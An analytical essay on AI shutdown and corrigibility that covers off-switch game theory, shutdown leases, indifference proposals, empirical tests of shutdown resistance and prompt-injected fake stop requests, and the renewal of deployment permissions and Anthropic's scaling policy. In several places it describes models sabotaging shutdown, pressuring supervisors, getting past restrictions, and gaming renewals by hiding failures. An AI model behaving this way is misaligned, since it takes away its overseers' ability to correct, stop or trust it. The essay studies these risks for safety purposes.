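*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that is trying to do what a human wants but isn't sure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Say the overnight agent has a risky fix for the live service. There is a 0.6 chance that the fix is worth +10 to the company and a 0.4 chance that it is worth −20. Switching off is worth 0. If the agent acts at once, the expected value is

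0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.

If it waits for an engineer who always decides correctly, she allows the good fix and blocks the bad one, so the expected value is

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The agent has a reason to leave its off switch alone, because the engineer's decision gives it information about what the company wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for the human's decision is never worse than the alternatives if the human decides correctly, and is strictly better if the agent thinks the action could turn out well or badly.

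### When nobody is there to decide

Their human is always at the switch. The following extension, which is not in their paper, lets the engineer be absent with probability s.

With a kill switch, nobody stops the agent while she is away, so the fix goes ahead and is worth −2 on average. With a lease, the fix doesn't happen while she is away, and the result is 0. The expected values are

kill switch: 6(1 − s) − 2s = 6 − 8s

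lease: 6(1 − s) = 6 − 6s.

| Chance that the engineer is absent | Kill switch | Lease |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | 6 |
| 25% | 4 | 4.5 |
| 50% | 2 | 3 |
| 75% | 0 | 1.5 |
| 100% | −2 | 0 |

The lease is better by 2s. In general, its advantage is −s times the expected value of the unsupervised action, so the restrictive default is better exactly when that expected value is negative. If somebody is always there, the choice of default makes no difference.

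Now suppose the fix is more promising, with a 0.8 chance of +10 and a 0.2 chance of −20. Acting unsupervised is worth +4 on average, and a reliable engineer raises this to +8. The kill switch gives 8 − 4s and the lease gives 8 − 8s, because under the lease the system forgoes the expected gain of 4 whenever she is absent.

The choice between a kill switch and a lease also changes what the agent has reason to do. Bypassing the reviewer is worth 4 to the agent. Under the kill switch, waiting for her is worth at least 4 however often she is away, so the agent never gains by bypassing her. Under the lease, waiting is worth less than 4 once she misses more than half her reviews. A company that uses leases but neglects the renewals therefore gives even a well-meaning agent a reason to bypass the leases.

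This is most dangerous when the agent is overconfident. If it believes its chance of success is 0.8 when it is really 0.6, it expects to gain 4 by bypassing an absent engineer, but the company's expected result is a loss of 2. This is another reason not to rely on the agent to enforce its own lease.

### Mistaken reviewers and certain agents

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that people make mistakes, and say that an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. If a human presses the switch at random, the robot learns nothing by waiting for the human's decision, and does at least as well by choosing for itself.

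Suppose the engineer is always present but makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the fix is good or bad. For the original fix, waiting is worth 6 − 14e, which beats switching off if she is wrong less than 43% of the time. For the more promising fix, waiting is worth 8 − 12e, which beats acting at once only if she is wrong less than a third of the time. An agent that is certain the fix is worth +10 gets 10 by acting and 10(1 − e) by waiting, so any chance of error gives it a reason to ignore her.

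These figures are based on all her mistakes being equally likely. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also modelled a human who errs less often when more is at stake, and found that the agent still had reason to wait only if its uncertainty was large enough to outweigh her mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the result to any pattern of beliefs and errors, and found that the agent's choice depends on only five statistics.

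Making the agent as unsure as possible wouldn't solve the problem, because it would then be too unsure to propose anything useful. Its uncertainty also has to cover the right things. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that if programmers make a mistake in specifying what people might want, the agent can lose its reason to obey a shutdown command. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that maximises people's inner satisfaction but isn't sure whether opiates or stimulants produce more of it. The agent will study that question, but it will still resist anyone who tries to stop it drugging people.

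The engineer is also the game's only source of information about what she wants. If the agent could learn this by reading her email, it might do better to disable the switch, read the email and then decide for itself.

### From blocking a stop to winning a renewal

Replacing a kill switch with a lease shifts an agent's incentive from blocking the stop message to securing the renewal message, which it needs to stay on.

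A small improvement in the odds of renewal is worth a lot to the agent. If each renewal succeeds with probability r, the agent can expect r/(1 − r) further terms, which is about 2.3 when r is 70% and 9 when r is 90%.

Much of what an agent could do to improve its chances of avoiding an early shutdown is what the company wants anyway, such as fixing more bugs and breaking fewer things. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, says, as most people would, that an agent is resisting shutdown if it avoids an early shutdown by manipulating the user, but not if it does so by satisfying the user.

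These can look alike to the engineer. The agent could pick easy bugs to improve its record, or write a summary that leaves out the failures. It could start moving the customer database at 11.30 every night, so that a refusal at midnight would be very disruptive. The agent need not plan any of this, because a company that keeps the agents its engineers renew most readily will tend to end up with agents that are good at getting renewed.

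The company can reduce the problem by taking the evidence from the monitor instead of the agent, and by refusing to let risky jobs run across the renewal time. (With a shutdown timer like the one in OpenAI's Model Spec, the assistant may draft the new scope that the user is asked to approve, which gives it some influence over the decision.)

An AI monitor might favour renewal as well. Fortune (2026) reported on a University of California study in which models acted to keep other models running, and did so more often when they knew other models were present. The researchers suggested that models may have learned this from human writing or have a general aversion to harming other agents. Whatever the cause, a company shouldn't assume that an AI monitor will be impartial about whether another AI stays on.

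### Making the agent indifferent

Researchers have tried to remove the incentive rather than guard every route to renewal. One proposal, utility indifference, adjusts the reward for shutting down so that it always equals the reward the agent would expect from continuing. In the earlier example, c would stay at 50 while a night's work was worth 50, and rise to 60 if new bug reports made the work worth 60.

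Soares and colleagues write this as follows. Let N be the agent's ordinary goal and S its goal of shutting down properly. If nobody presses the button, the agent scores N. If somebody does, it scores S + f, where

f = (expected N if nobody presses) − (expected S if somebody does),

with both expectations depending on the action the agent takes first. The expected score is then the same whether or not anybody presses the button, so the agent won't give up even one bug fix to influence the staff.

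The agent won't give up even a bug fix to protect the shutdown system. It will start sub-agents that ignore stop orders if doing so saves a second, because the compensation term f makes up for whatever it loses on the shutdown objective S. Giving sub-agents permissions that end when the parent agent's do would prevent much of this.

Indifference can also give an agent a reason to cause its own shutdown after bad luck. Suppose a coin toss will give the agent 10 points for heads and nothing for tails. If it only watches, its expected score is 5. If it builds a small arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected score given no press rises to 10, and f raises the score after a press to match. The agent therefore builds the arm. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent unable to reach its own button might do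 something destructive after bad luck to make people press it.

### Learning as if nobody interrupted

Safe interruptibility, which Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2016, deals with agents that learn from experience. If engineers often halt the overnight agent when it works on the payment system, it may learn that payment bugs bring little reward and start avoiding them. It may also learn to work on them when nobody is watching.

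Some learning methods avoid this. Q-learning, for example, judges each step by the best action the agent could take next, rather than the one it actually took, so a forced stop doesn't count against the step before it. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the result, such methods can learn the same behaviour they would have learned without interruptions, given some limits on how often people interrupt.

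But an agent can learn as if nobody interferes without learning to accept interference. If it can read the company's procedures, it may work out that a shutdown would mean 30 fewer bug fixes, even if nobody has ever stopped it. Safe interruptibility keeps interruptions from distorting what the agent learns, but largely leaves open what a capable planner will do with what it knows about shutdown.

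### No preference about when to stop

Thornley proposes training agents to have no preference between runs of different lengths. Among runs that last until midnight, the agent prefers those with more bugs fixed, and likewise among runs that last until morning. But it has no preference between any midnight run and any morning run, however many bugs each one fixes. In practice, it picks a length at random and then does as well as it can within that length.

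This differs from ordinary indifference. If you were exactly indifferent between two ice creams, adding chocolate chips to one would make you choose it. Thornley's agent would still choose at random between being shut down sooner and later, however much either option was improved. Thornley argues that this, together with some other conditions, makes the agent act as though it couldn't affect its chances of being shut down at any moment. It would then have no reason to give up anything to keep running longer.

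Some philosophers object that such an agent could be led through a series of trades and end up paying for something it could have had for free, and so might abandon this pattern of preferences. Thornley replies that the agent can avoid such trades by making a plan and sticking to it.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested a way of training agents to choose randomly between shorter and longer runs. The agents collected coins on small grids, where pressing a button gave them more time. An agent that kept choosing the same length earned less. With two possible lengths, repeating the first run's length earned about 95% of the normal reward on the second run, and switching earned about 105%. The agent couldn't remember its earlier choices, so its best strategy was to choose between the two lengths at random.

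On 200 grids that the agents hadn't seen in training, two versions scored 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality, which measures how evenly they chose among the lengths. They scored 0.74 and 0.75 for usefulness, which was 11% and 18% higher than agents with ordinary training. A language model choosing from five written options scored 0.96 for neutrality and 1.0 for usefulness.

Those usefulness scores compare each agent with the best possible result for the length it chose, so they don't count coins lost by choosing a short run. Thorstad calls this loss a safety tax. On one of Cullen and colleagues' grids, a short run can earn 2 coins and a long run 4. An ordinary agent takes the long run and gets 4, while a perfectly neutral one chooses each length half the time and averages 3. The neutral agent would still choose the long run only half the time if it offered 400 coins.

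Much of this drawback might be acceptable for an agent on a lease. A neutral agent would have no reason to flatter the engineer at midnight or to spend effort requesting a renewal, so the company would have to handle renewals itself, as it probably should anyway. It is harder to know whether training on coins and multiple-choice questions will carry over to an agent that runs a company's software.

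### Agents that seek shutdown

Goldstein and Robinson's *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) instead proposes giving the agent the final goal of being shut down, and letting people make it do useful work first. If the agent ever found a way to escape their control, it would shut itself down. The shutdown would act as a tripwire, warning people that the agent had become dangerously capable.

The main objection comes from Soares and colleagues' result about setting c too high. An agent that can't reach its own button may manipulate or frighten people into pressing it. Goldstein and Robinson think this problem is not so serious. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) raises a more practical objection, that such an agent is fairly safe but will shut down instead of doing its job.

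A lease makes it harder to get useful work from a shutdown-seeking agent. If the overnight agent's authority ends at midnight anyway, a patient agent can reach its goal by doing nothing. The company would have to offer an earlier shutdown as the reward for finishing the work, and an impatient agent might then find it quicker to cause trouble.

### What models have done in tests

In July 2025, Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, described experiments in which models solved simple maths problems. Partway through, each model received a notice that its computer would shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of the first 100 runs. Three OpenAI models sometimes sabotaged it even when told to allow it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied when given that instruction, and Grok 3 and two Claude 4 models never resisted.

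Some critics said the instructions conflicted, since a model can't both finish its problems and let itself be shut down. Palisade's clearer wording reduced resistance, but OpenAI's codex-mini still resisted in 47% of runs when told to allow shutdown even with the task unfinished.

Thorstad describes a later paper in which the same researchers tested 13 models. Three of them, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling them to comply cut resistance to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction put shutdown above everything else. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated resistance in three models by also explaining how to let the shutdown happen. Resistance stayed at zero when they told the models that a more capable system would replace them.

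A one-week student project published by BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, repeated part of this with OpenAI's o4-mini. The model resisted shutdown in about 15% of 100 runs with Palisade's wording, compared with 23.4% in Palisade's own test. It never resisted in 100 runs with wording like DeepMind's, though that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

These results suggest that the models were mostly trying to finish the task, not to survive. (Palisade did find more resistance when it warned models that they would never run again, but thought the models had probably recognised the story as fiction.) This is somewhat reassuring, because clear instructions can change the behaviour, and an agent that is only trying to finish its task has no reason to resist once the task is done. A lease that ends between jobs should therefore meet less resistance than one that ends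 mid-job. But the overnight agent nearly always has another bug to fix, and its motive makes little difference to the engineer trying to stop it.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviewed two studies of self-preservation and rated the evidence as weakly positive. One study placed 16 models in invented crises, and some, including Claude 4, pressured a fictional supervisor to call off a shutdown. Harmful action was the only way for the model to preserve its goal in that scenario, so it may have been treating the scenario as a puzzle to solve. Neither study examined slower strategies, such as hiding abilities or gathering resources. This is a serious gap for leases, because a model could try to influence renewals gradually, without any crisis like the ones tested.

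### Genuine stop requests and fake ones

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, run in October. The researchers took recordings of AI agents working on programming tasks, inserted a stop request at different points, and observed what seven models did next. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from their operator. Across 63,000 trials, the models failed to comply 0.8% of the time on one set of tasks, 3.6% on another and 1.4% on recordings of real developers' sessions.

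Some models confirmed from the signature that the request was genuine and carried on anyway. This accounted for 61% of the failures on the developers' sessions. Models' stated reasons for continuing were often that the task came first or was nearly finished. One model decided to work faster after it was warned that the budget was almost gone and ordered to stop.

Biyani and colleagues also ran the requests without signatures. In a further test, they hid fake stop requests in files that the agents read during their work, where the right response was to keep going. The results on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, were:

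| Model | Ignored a genuine request it could check | Ignored a genuine request it couldn't check | Obeyed a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |

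When shutdown orders were unsigned, the models that were easiest to stop were also the easiest to trick. This supports signing the orders, and it supports expiring permissions even more strongly. If a lease runs out and the company's servers refuse the agent's keys, there is no shutdown message for the agent to judge. Attackers would have to forge renewals instead, and a server can check a signature far more reliably than a language model can judge whether an email is genuine.

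In the runs without signatures, 77% of the failures across the programming benchmarks were silent, meaning the model kept working without refusing or asking for more time. A company that watched only for refusals would miss most of the failures.

The true rates could be higher or lower. Other AI models, acting as judges, easily recognised the benchmark tests as tests, though the recordings of real developers' work looked more natural. The researchers also blocked any commands the models issued after the request, so they measured only a model's first response, not how far it would go. As Biyani and colleagues point out, an agent that persuaded its operator never to request a stop would score as perfectly compliant.

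### The model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes problems that arose in internal use rather than in a shutdown test. OpenAI had given some staff access to a model designed to work by itself for very long periods. Earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case it spent about an hour getting past a restriction and then published a result that it had been told to share only inside the company. OpenAI's existing tests had not caught this kind of behaviour, and the company paused the deployment.

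The model was trying to finish its work when a restriction got in the way, and nobody had threatened to shut it down. An expired lease would also block its work, so a model this persistent might treat the end of its authority as another obstacle.

Persistence matters because small chances add up. Suppose each attempt to get past a restriction has a 1% chance of success, independently of the others, and the agent makes one attempt a minute. It has a 45% chance of succeeding within an hour and a 99% chance within eight. Real attempts aren't independent, and a good agent learns from its failures, which raises its chances further. A short lease limits the number of attempts, unless the agent is trying to get past the lease itself.

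OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs. A model told to stop at midnight might therefore forget the instruction by then, which is another reason to enforce the deadline outside the model.

Before restoring access, OpenAI built new tests from the incidents and trained the model to retain its instructions. It also added a monitor that reviews the work as a whole, because steps that seem harmless individually can add up to something nobody would have approved. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if it was a false alarm. When OpenAI replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious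 attempts to get around the safeguards.

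## Deployment permissions that must be renewed

OpenAI may have been right to restore staff access to its persistent model, but it acted as its own regulator and chose the timing. A renewable deployment permission lets a developer use a whole model, or offer it to customers, for a limited term. Before the next term starts, the developer has to show that the model is still safe enough.

Such a permission has five parts:

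1. The term: how long the permission lasts, and which events end it early.
2. The renewal test: what the developer has to show.
3. The burden of proof: who loses if the evidence is unclear.
4. The decider: who judges the evidence.
5. The rule for silence: what happens if the term runs out before anyone decides.

The burden of proof alone can decide whether a permission is renewed. Suppose that after testing, there is still a 30% chance that a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. On this evidence, the permission ends if the developer has to show that the chance is below 5%, but continues if a regulator has to show that it is above 50%.

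The failure direction depends on what happens when a deployment permission reaches its expiry date and nobody has decided whether to renew it. If the permission stays in force until somebody decides, the date is little more than a reminder to review it.

### Conditional drug approval in Europe

The European Union has run a system with all five parts since 2006. It lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease before the usual evidence is complete, on condition that the company finishes the trials. The approval lasts one year. To renew it, the company reports on the unfinished trials and argues that the drug's benefits still outweigh its risks. An expert committee at the European Medicines Agency advises the European Commission, which decides whether to renew. If the company applied on time, the drug stays on sale until the Commission decides.

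Refusals have been rare. When the agency reviewed the first ten years, it counted 30 conditional approvals. Eleven had become ordinary approvals, 17 were still conditional, and companies had withdrawn two for commercial reasons. The authorities had not revoked or suspended any. It is unclear from the count alone whether this is because all 30 drugs deserved to stay or because officials find it hard to take away a drug that patients are already using.

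Translarna, a drug for the muscle-wasting disease Duchenne, shows how slow a refusal can be. It won conditional approval in 2014. In September 2023 the expert committee recommended against renewal because further trials had not confirmed that the drug worked. The company asked the committee to reconsider, but it confirmed its view in January 2024. The Commission then sent the case back, and the committee recommended against renewal twice more. The Commission refused renewal in March 2025, so a one-year permission stayed in force for 18 months after the first negative opinion.

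Follow-up evidence also tends to be late. The United States has a similar scheme without the yearly expiry. In 2022 the health department's inspector general found that 104 approvals under it had unfinished follow-up trials. About a third of those approvals had a trial past its original due date.

In the United States, a nuclear reactor can keep running after its licence expires if its owner has already applied for renewal and the regulator has not yet decided. The licence of Indian Point 2, a reactor north of New York City, expired in September 2013. Its owner had applied for renewal in 2007, so the reactor kept running legally until the regulator renewed the licence in 2018.

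These rules are lenient because an official's late paperwork shouldn't deprive a patient of a drug or a city of electricity. An AI developer often has a better fallback because it can return customers to the previous model, whose permission is still current. A regulator could therefore let the new model keep running on a late application for, say, 30 days, and then require the switch.

### Safety cases with an expiry date

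The renewal test for an AI model could be a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The main claim rests on smaller claims, and each of those rests on evidence. A safety case for letting the overnight agent work on the live service might include these:

| Claim | Evidence | What makes it stale |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't disable its monitor | Hired testers told it to try, and it failed | A new model or new tools |
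| The monitor catches dangerous actions | It caught most of those that testers planted | A new kind of work |
| Staff can undo what the monitor misses | They restored the database in a drill | Staff leave, or the backup system changes |

The argument fails if any of these claims does, so the permission should end when the first one goes stale.

For a claim that a model is too weak to do something dangerous, the developer can estimate how long the evidence will last. Say a model completes 10% of the tasks in a weapons-related test, the danger line is 40%, and better prompts and tools double the score every six months without any retraining. The time to reach the line is

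6 × log₂(40/10) = 12 months.

If a new round of tests takes three months, the permission should last at most nine months. If the score doubled every six weeks, it would reach the threshold in three months, and the tests would take up the whole term.

To assess biological risk, Anthropic (2026) supported a long laboratory trial of how much its models help people. It reported that the results remained ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

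*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) argues that safety cases would be a poor way to slow AI development. Nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable of being dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgments while under great pressure to approve, and companies would carry on as before with the auditors' approval. A test at deployment may also come too late, because thieves could steal a company's research discoveries before it deploys anything.

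Europe's record with drugs supports the worry about pressure, and drug regulators at least have trials with agreed methods. But a strict burden of proof would keep a dangerous model off the market if nobody could make a convincing case for it, so Westover's objection is a prediction that the burden wouldn't stay strict.

### Anthropic's promise of 2023

The longest test of that prediction is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules the company wrote for itself in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) restates the company's promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, and to pause if its models outgrew its safeguards.

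The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 covered the models of the time, and ASL-3 was a stricter set for more dangerous ones. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined, hoping to fill them in later. It would test its models at least every three months to see whether they needed the next level.

In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished its latest round of tests three days late, and that some of the tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It judged the risk from these lapses minimal, and it was probably right. The new version of its policy extended the interval between tests to six months, because quarterly deadlines had led to rushed testing.

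That is a fair reason, but the same company had set the deadline, missed it and doubled the time allowed. The policy set a term and required a test, but it imposed no restrictions while the test was overdue.

The October version also explicitly required Anthropic to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each danger threshold. In March 2025, Anthropic dropped another promise, to write the tests for the next safety level before building models that reached the current one.

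### Safeguards without proof of danger

The burden of proof affected how Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic hadn't established that the model could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, but it couldn't rule it out either. It therefore applied the ASL-3 safeguards, including classifiers that block dangerous requests and tighter security against theft of the model.

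Here a restrictive default worked as intended on a flagship product in a competitive market. The restriction was also fairly light, since the model still launched and Anthropic later described the cost of the safeguards as reasonable. A rule that kept the model off the market would have been a much harder test.

Eight days before the launch, Anthropic had narrowed the range of attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand. The standard already excluded the most capable insiders working for a hostile state, and the new text excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main danger was large numbers of people getting around the safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model hardly changed the risk. The argument is plausible, but the timing is awkward because the company was relaxing a requirement it would soon have to meet.

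Another danger is that a model could do the work of Anthropic's own junior researchers. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 could not, but that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and took "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

### Version 3.0

Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the unconditional promise to hold back models without adequate safeguards. The policy now separates the safeguards Anthropic thinks the whole industry should have from what it plans to do regardless of its rivals. It also adds a public roadmap of safety goals, which are "not hard commitments", and a risk report every three to six months.

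Anthropic gave three main reasons. The thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected, so crossing one didn't persuade anybody else to act. Governments had moved slowly and cared more about competitiveness. One company might also be unable to implement the highest safeguards alone, since the think tank RAND had described security against the most capable attackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but thought that would defeat the purpose of the policy.

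It also argued that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because the least careful developers would then set the pace and careful ones could no longer do safety research at the frontier.

Rivals continuing their work is not enough to support that argument. Suppose Anthropic's models add 2 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe and its rivals' models add 6. If Anthropic pauses and its rivals continue unchanged, the total falls from 8 points to 6. The pause increases the total risk only if it pushes the rivals' share above 8 points, for example because they stop copying Anthropic's safeguards.

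Anthropic's rivals have copied some of its safety measures. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first one. But a company that profits from going ahead is a poor judge of how much good its example does. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy partly allows for this by requiring the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an Anthropic oversight body, to approve the risk report if a comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. Otherwise, the chief executive and one other officer decide.

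In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, welcomed the reports and the roadmap, though both still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. GovAI preferred that the company be honest about its constraints rather than make promises it wouldn't keep. But it also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post published the same day by an Anthropic employee, points out that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might drop key promises if other developers made no similar ones. This makes the old policy weaker than many readers thought. The 2023 promise lasted 29 months, and Anthropic withdrew it before reaching the levels it expected to find hardest.

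The new system of public goals can evidently get work done. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished one goal in October 2026, almost three months early. It had built an automated system for finding ways past its biological-weapons classifiers, aiming to match everything outside bounty hunters could find. But if Anthropic had missed the date, it would have had to say so, and its models would have stayed on sale.

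The risk reports look much like safety cases. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the section on misaligned models rests on eight claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. Anthropic acknowledges that abilities might change suddenly as models grow. The report also includes a review of the assessment by Claude, which may have an interest in the outcome. But the reports don't expire. Each can describe the situation up to 30 days before publication, so its information may be seven months old by the time the next one is due. Anthropic promises extra updates for some much riskier models, which would shorten this delay.

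### What Anthropic promises about its competitors

Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, and had said more plainly that it remained free to pause whenever it thought best. The firmest promises to delay are in an appendix on competitors and concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross a threshold for automating AI research. The last row of this table is not in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), but follows from the other three rows.

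| What Anthropic knows | What it promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no rival will soon have a highly capable model | Delay until it has a strong argument that the risk is contained, or no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | Delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs |
| Strong evidence that one rival has a much better safeguard at a cost Anthropic could match | A significant effort to catch up, but not necessarily a delay |
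| Rivals are close behind and some are careless, or Anthropic can't tell | No promise to delay |

The last row probably describes the real world. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". With rivals that close, Anthropic would seldom have clear evidence that none will soon catch up, though Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

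Forethought's earlier *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* suggested that each company promise not to advance faster than it safely could, except where keeping the promise would leave it behind a "demonstrably less cautious competitor". A company that knows nothing about its rivals could not meet that burden of proof and would have to slow down, whereas Anthropic's appendix allows it to continue.

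OpenAI and Google also have exceptions that depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it didn't meaningfully add to the overall danger, and stay more protective than the other developer. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework stated more vaguely that the company's adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether others across the field adopted similar ones.

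OpenAI's conditions are the most demanding of the three as written, though OpenAI would judge whether it had met them. The three companies watch each other, so a careless release by one could give the other two grounds to loosen their rules.

### The threshold of November 2026

The threshold for automating AI research soon mattered in practice, and Anthropic had kept rewriting it. In February 2026, a model would cross it if it could compress two years of earlier AI progress into one. By July, Anthropic had to observe or expect progress at double the normal rate, with AI plausibly responsible for much of the increase. Steady progress didn't meet the threshold, even if AI was all that stopped it from slowing sharply. (A model able to replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost would also meet it.) Anthropic reasoned that steady progress gives no sign of a runaway acceleration,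 and admitted that the idea had "proven difficult to operationalize".

METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Readers can check little of the reasoning because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

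Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, which based the claim on what the company expected from future models, not on what it had seen in current ones. A document from the day before said that Anthropic's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

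Zinner is right that both statements can be true, but they make it hard to tell what crossing the threshold triggered. When a model crosses it, the policy requires an outside review if Anthropic has cut important information from the public risk report, and the promises about competitors start to apply. Nothing stops automatically, whereas the 2023 promise would have required Anthropic to have adequate safeguards in place before training or deploying such a model.

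On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had voluntarily delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable.

### What state laws require

Anthropic can change its own policy at any time, but not the law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, usually within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the act covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report an incident, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's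 SB 315 takes effect at the same time. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

None of the three is known to make a model's deployment lapse. A company that skips a report or fails to publish its framework breaks the law and the state can seek a fine, but the model stays available. New York comes closest to a licence because it requires large developers to register. Registration identifies the company to the state but doesn't require it to prove that its models are safe.

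New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is small for a company with $500 million in annual revenue. Such a company takes in that much in under 18 hours.

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the deployment of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed the ban. Even the original bill set no expiry date on deployment, so the state would have had to notice the risk and go to court to enforce the ban.

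The Illinois audits could fairly easily become part of a renewable permission, because they are already annual and done by an outside auditor. A legislature would only have to add that a developer without a satisfactory audit may not offer its newest model until it has one, though that clause would be far harder to pass than the rest of the law.

### Amodei's proposal

In June 2026, Amodei wrote that transparency laws and similar measures were "not enough". In November, he outlined a federal law that would go further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Companies would assess the risks of each new frontier model, government agencies or licensed testers would test it, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that the government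 could block a model's release, or its training and use inside the company, if the model posed an unacceptable risk to the public. A defined administrative process would guard against arbitrary or secret decisions.

A federal law would deal with Anthropic's main reason for abandoning its own promise. Amodei argues that the public is at risk if even one company defects, and a binding law would hold every American rival to the same rule. It wouldn't bind Chinese developers, whom Amodei would hold back with export controls and better security. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) doubts this would be enough. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably need an international agreement.

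Legislators would have to decide who bears the burden of proof, because the outline doesn't specify it. If the government may block a model that presents an unacceptable risk, it apparently has to find the risk first, so a model it hasn't examined can go ahead. But *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) also quotes Amodei as wanting to block models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. That could put the burden on the developer, depending on who has to show that the improvements match.

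Amodei proposes a waiting period to prevent AI models from building their own successors without human involvement. A company couldn't use a much more capable model to improve future ones for an initial 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend the wait substantially.

Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, has modelled how much time the various waits would buy. The estimates are medians with wide uncertainty.

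| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days, by law | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days, if Anthropic keeps to it throughout | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

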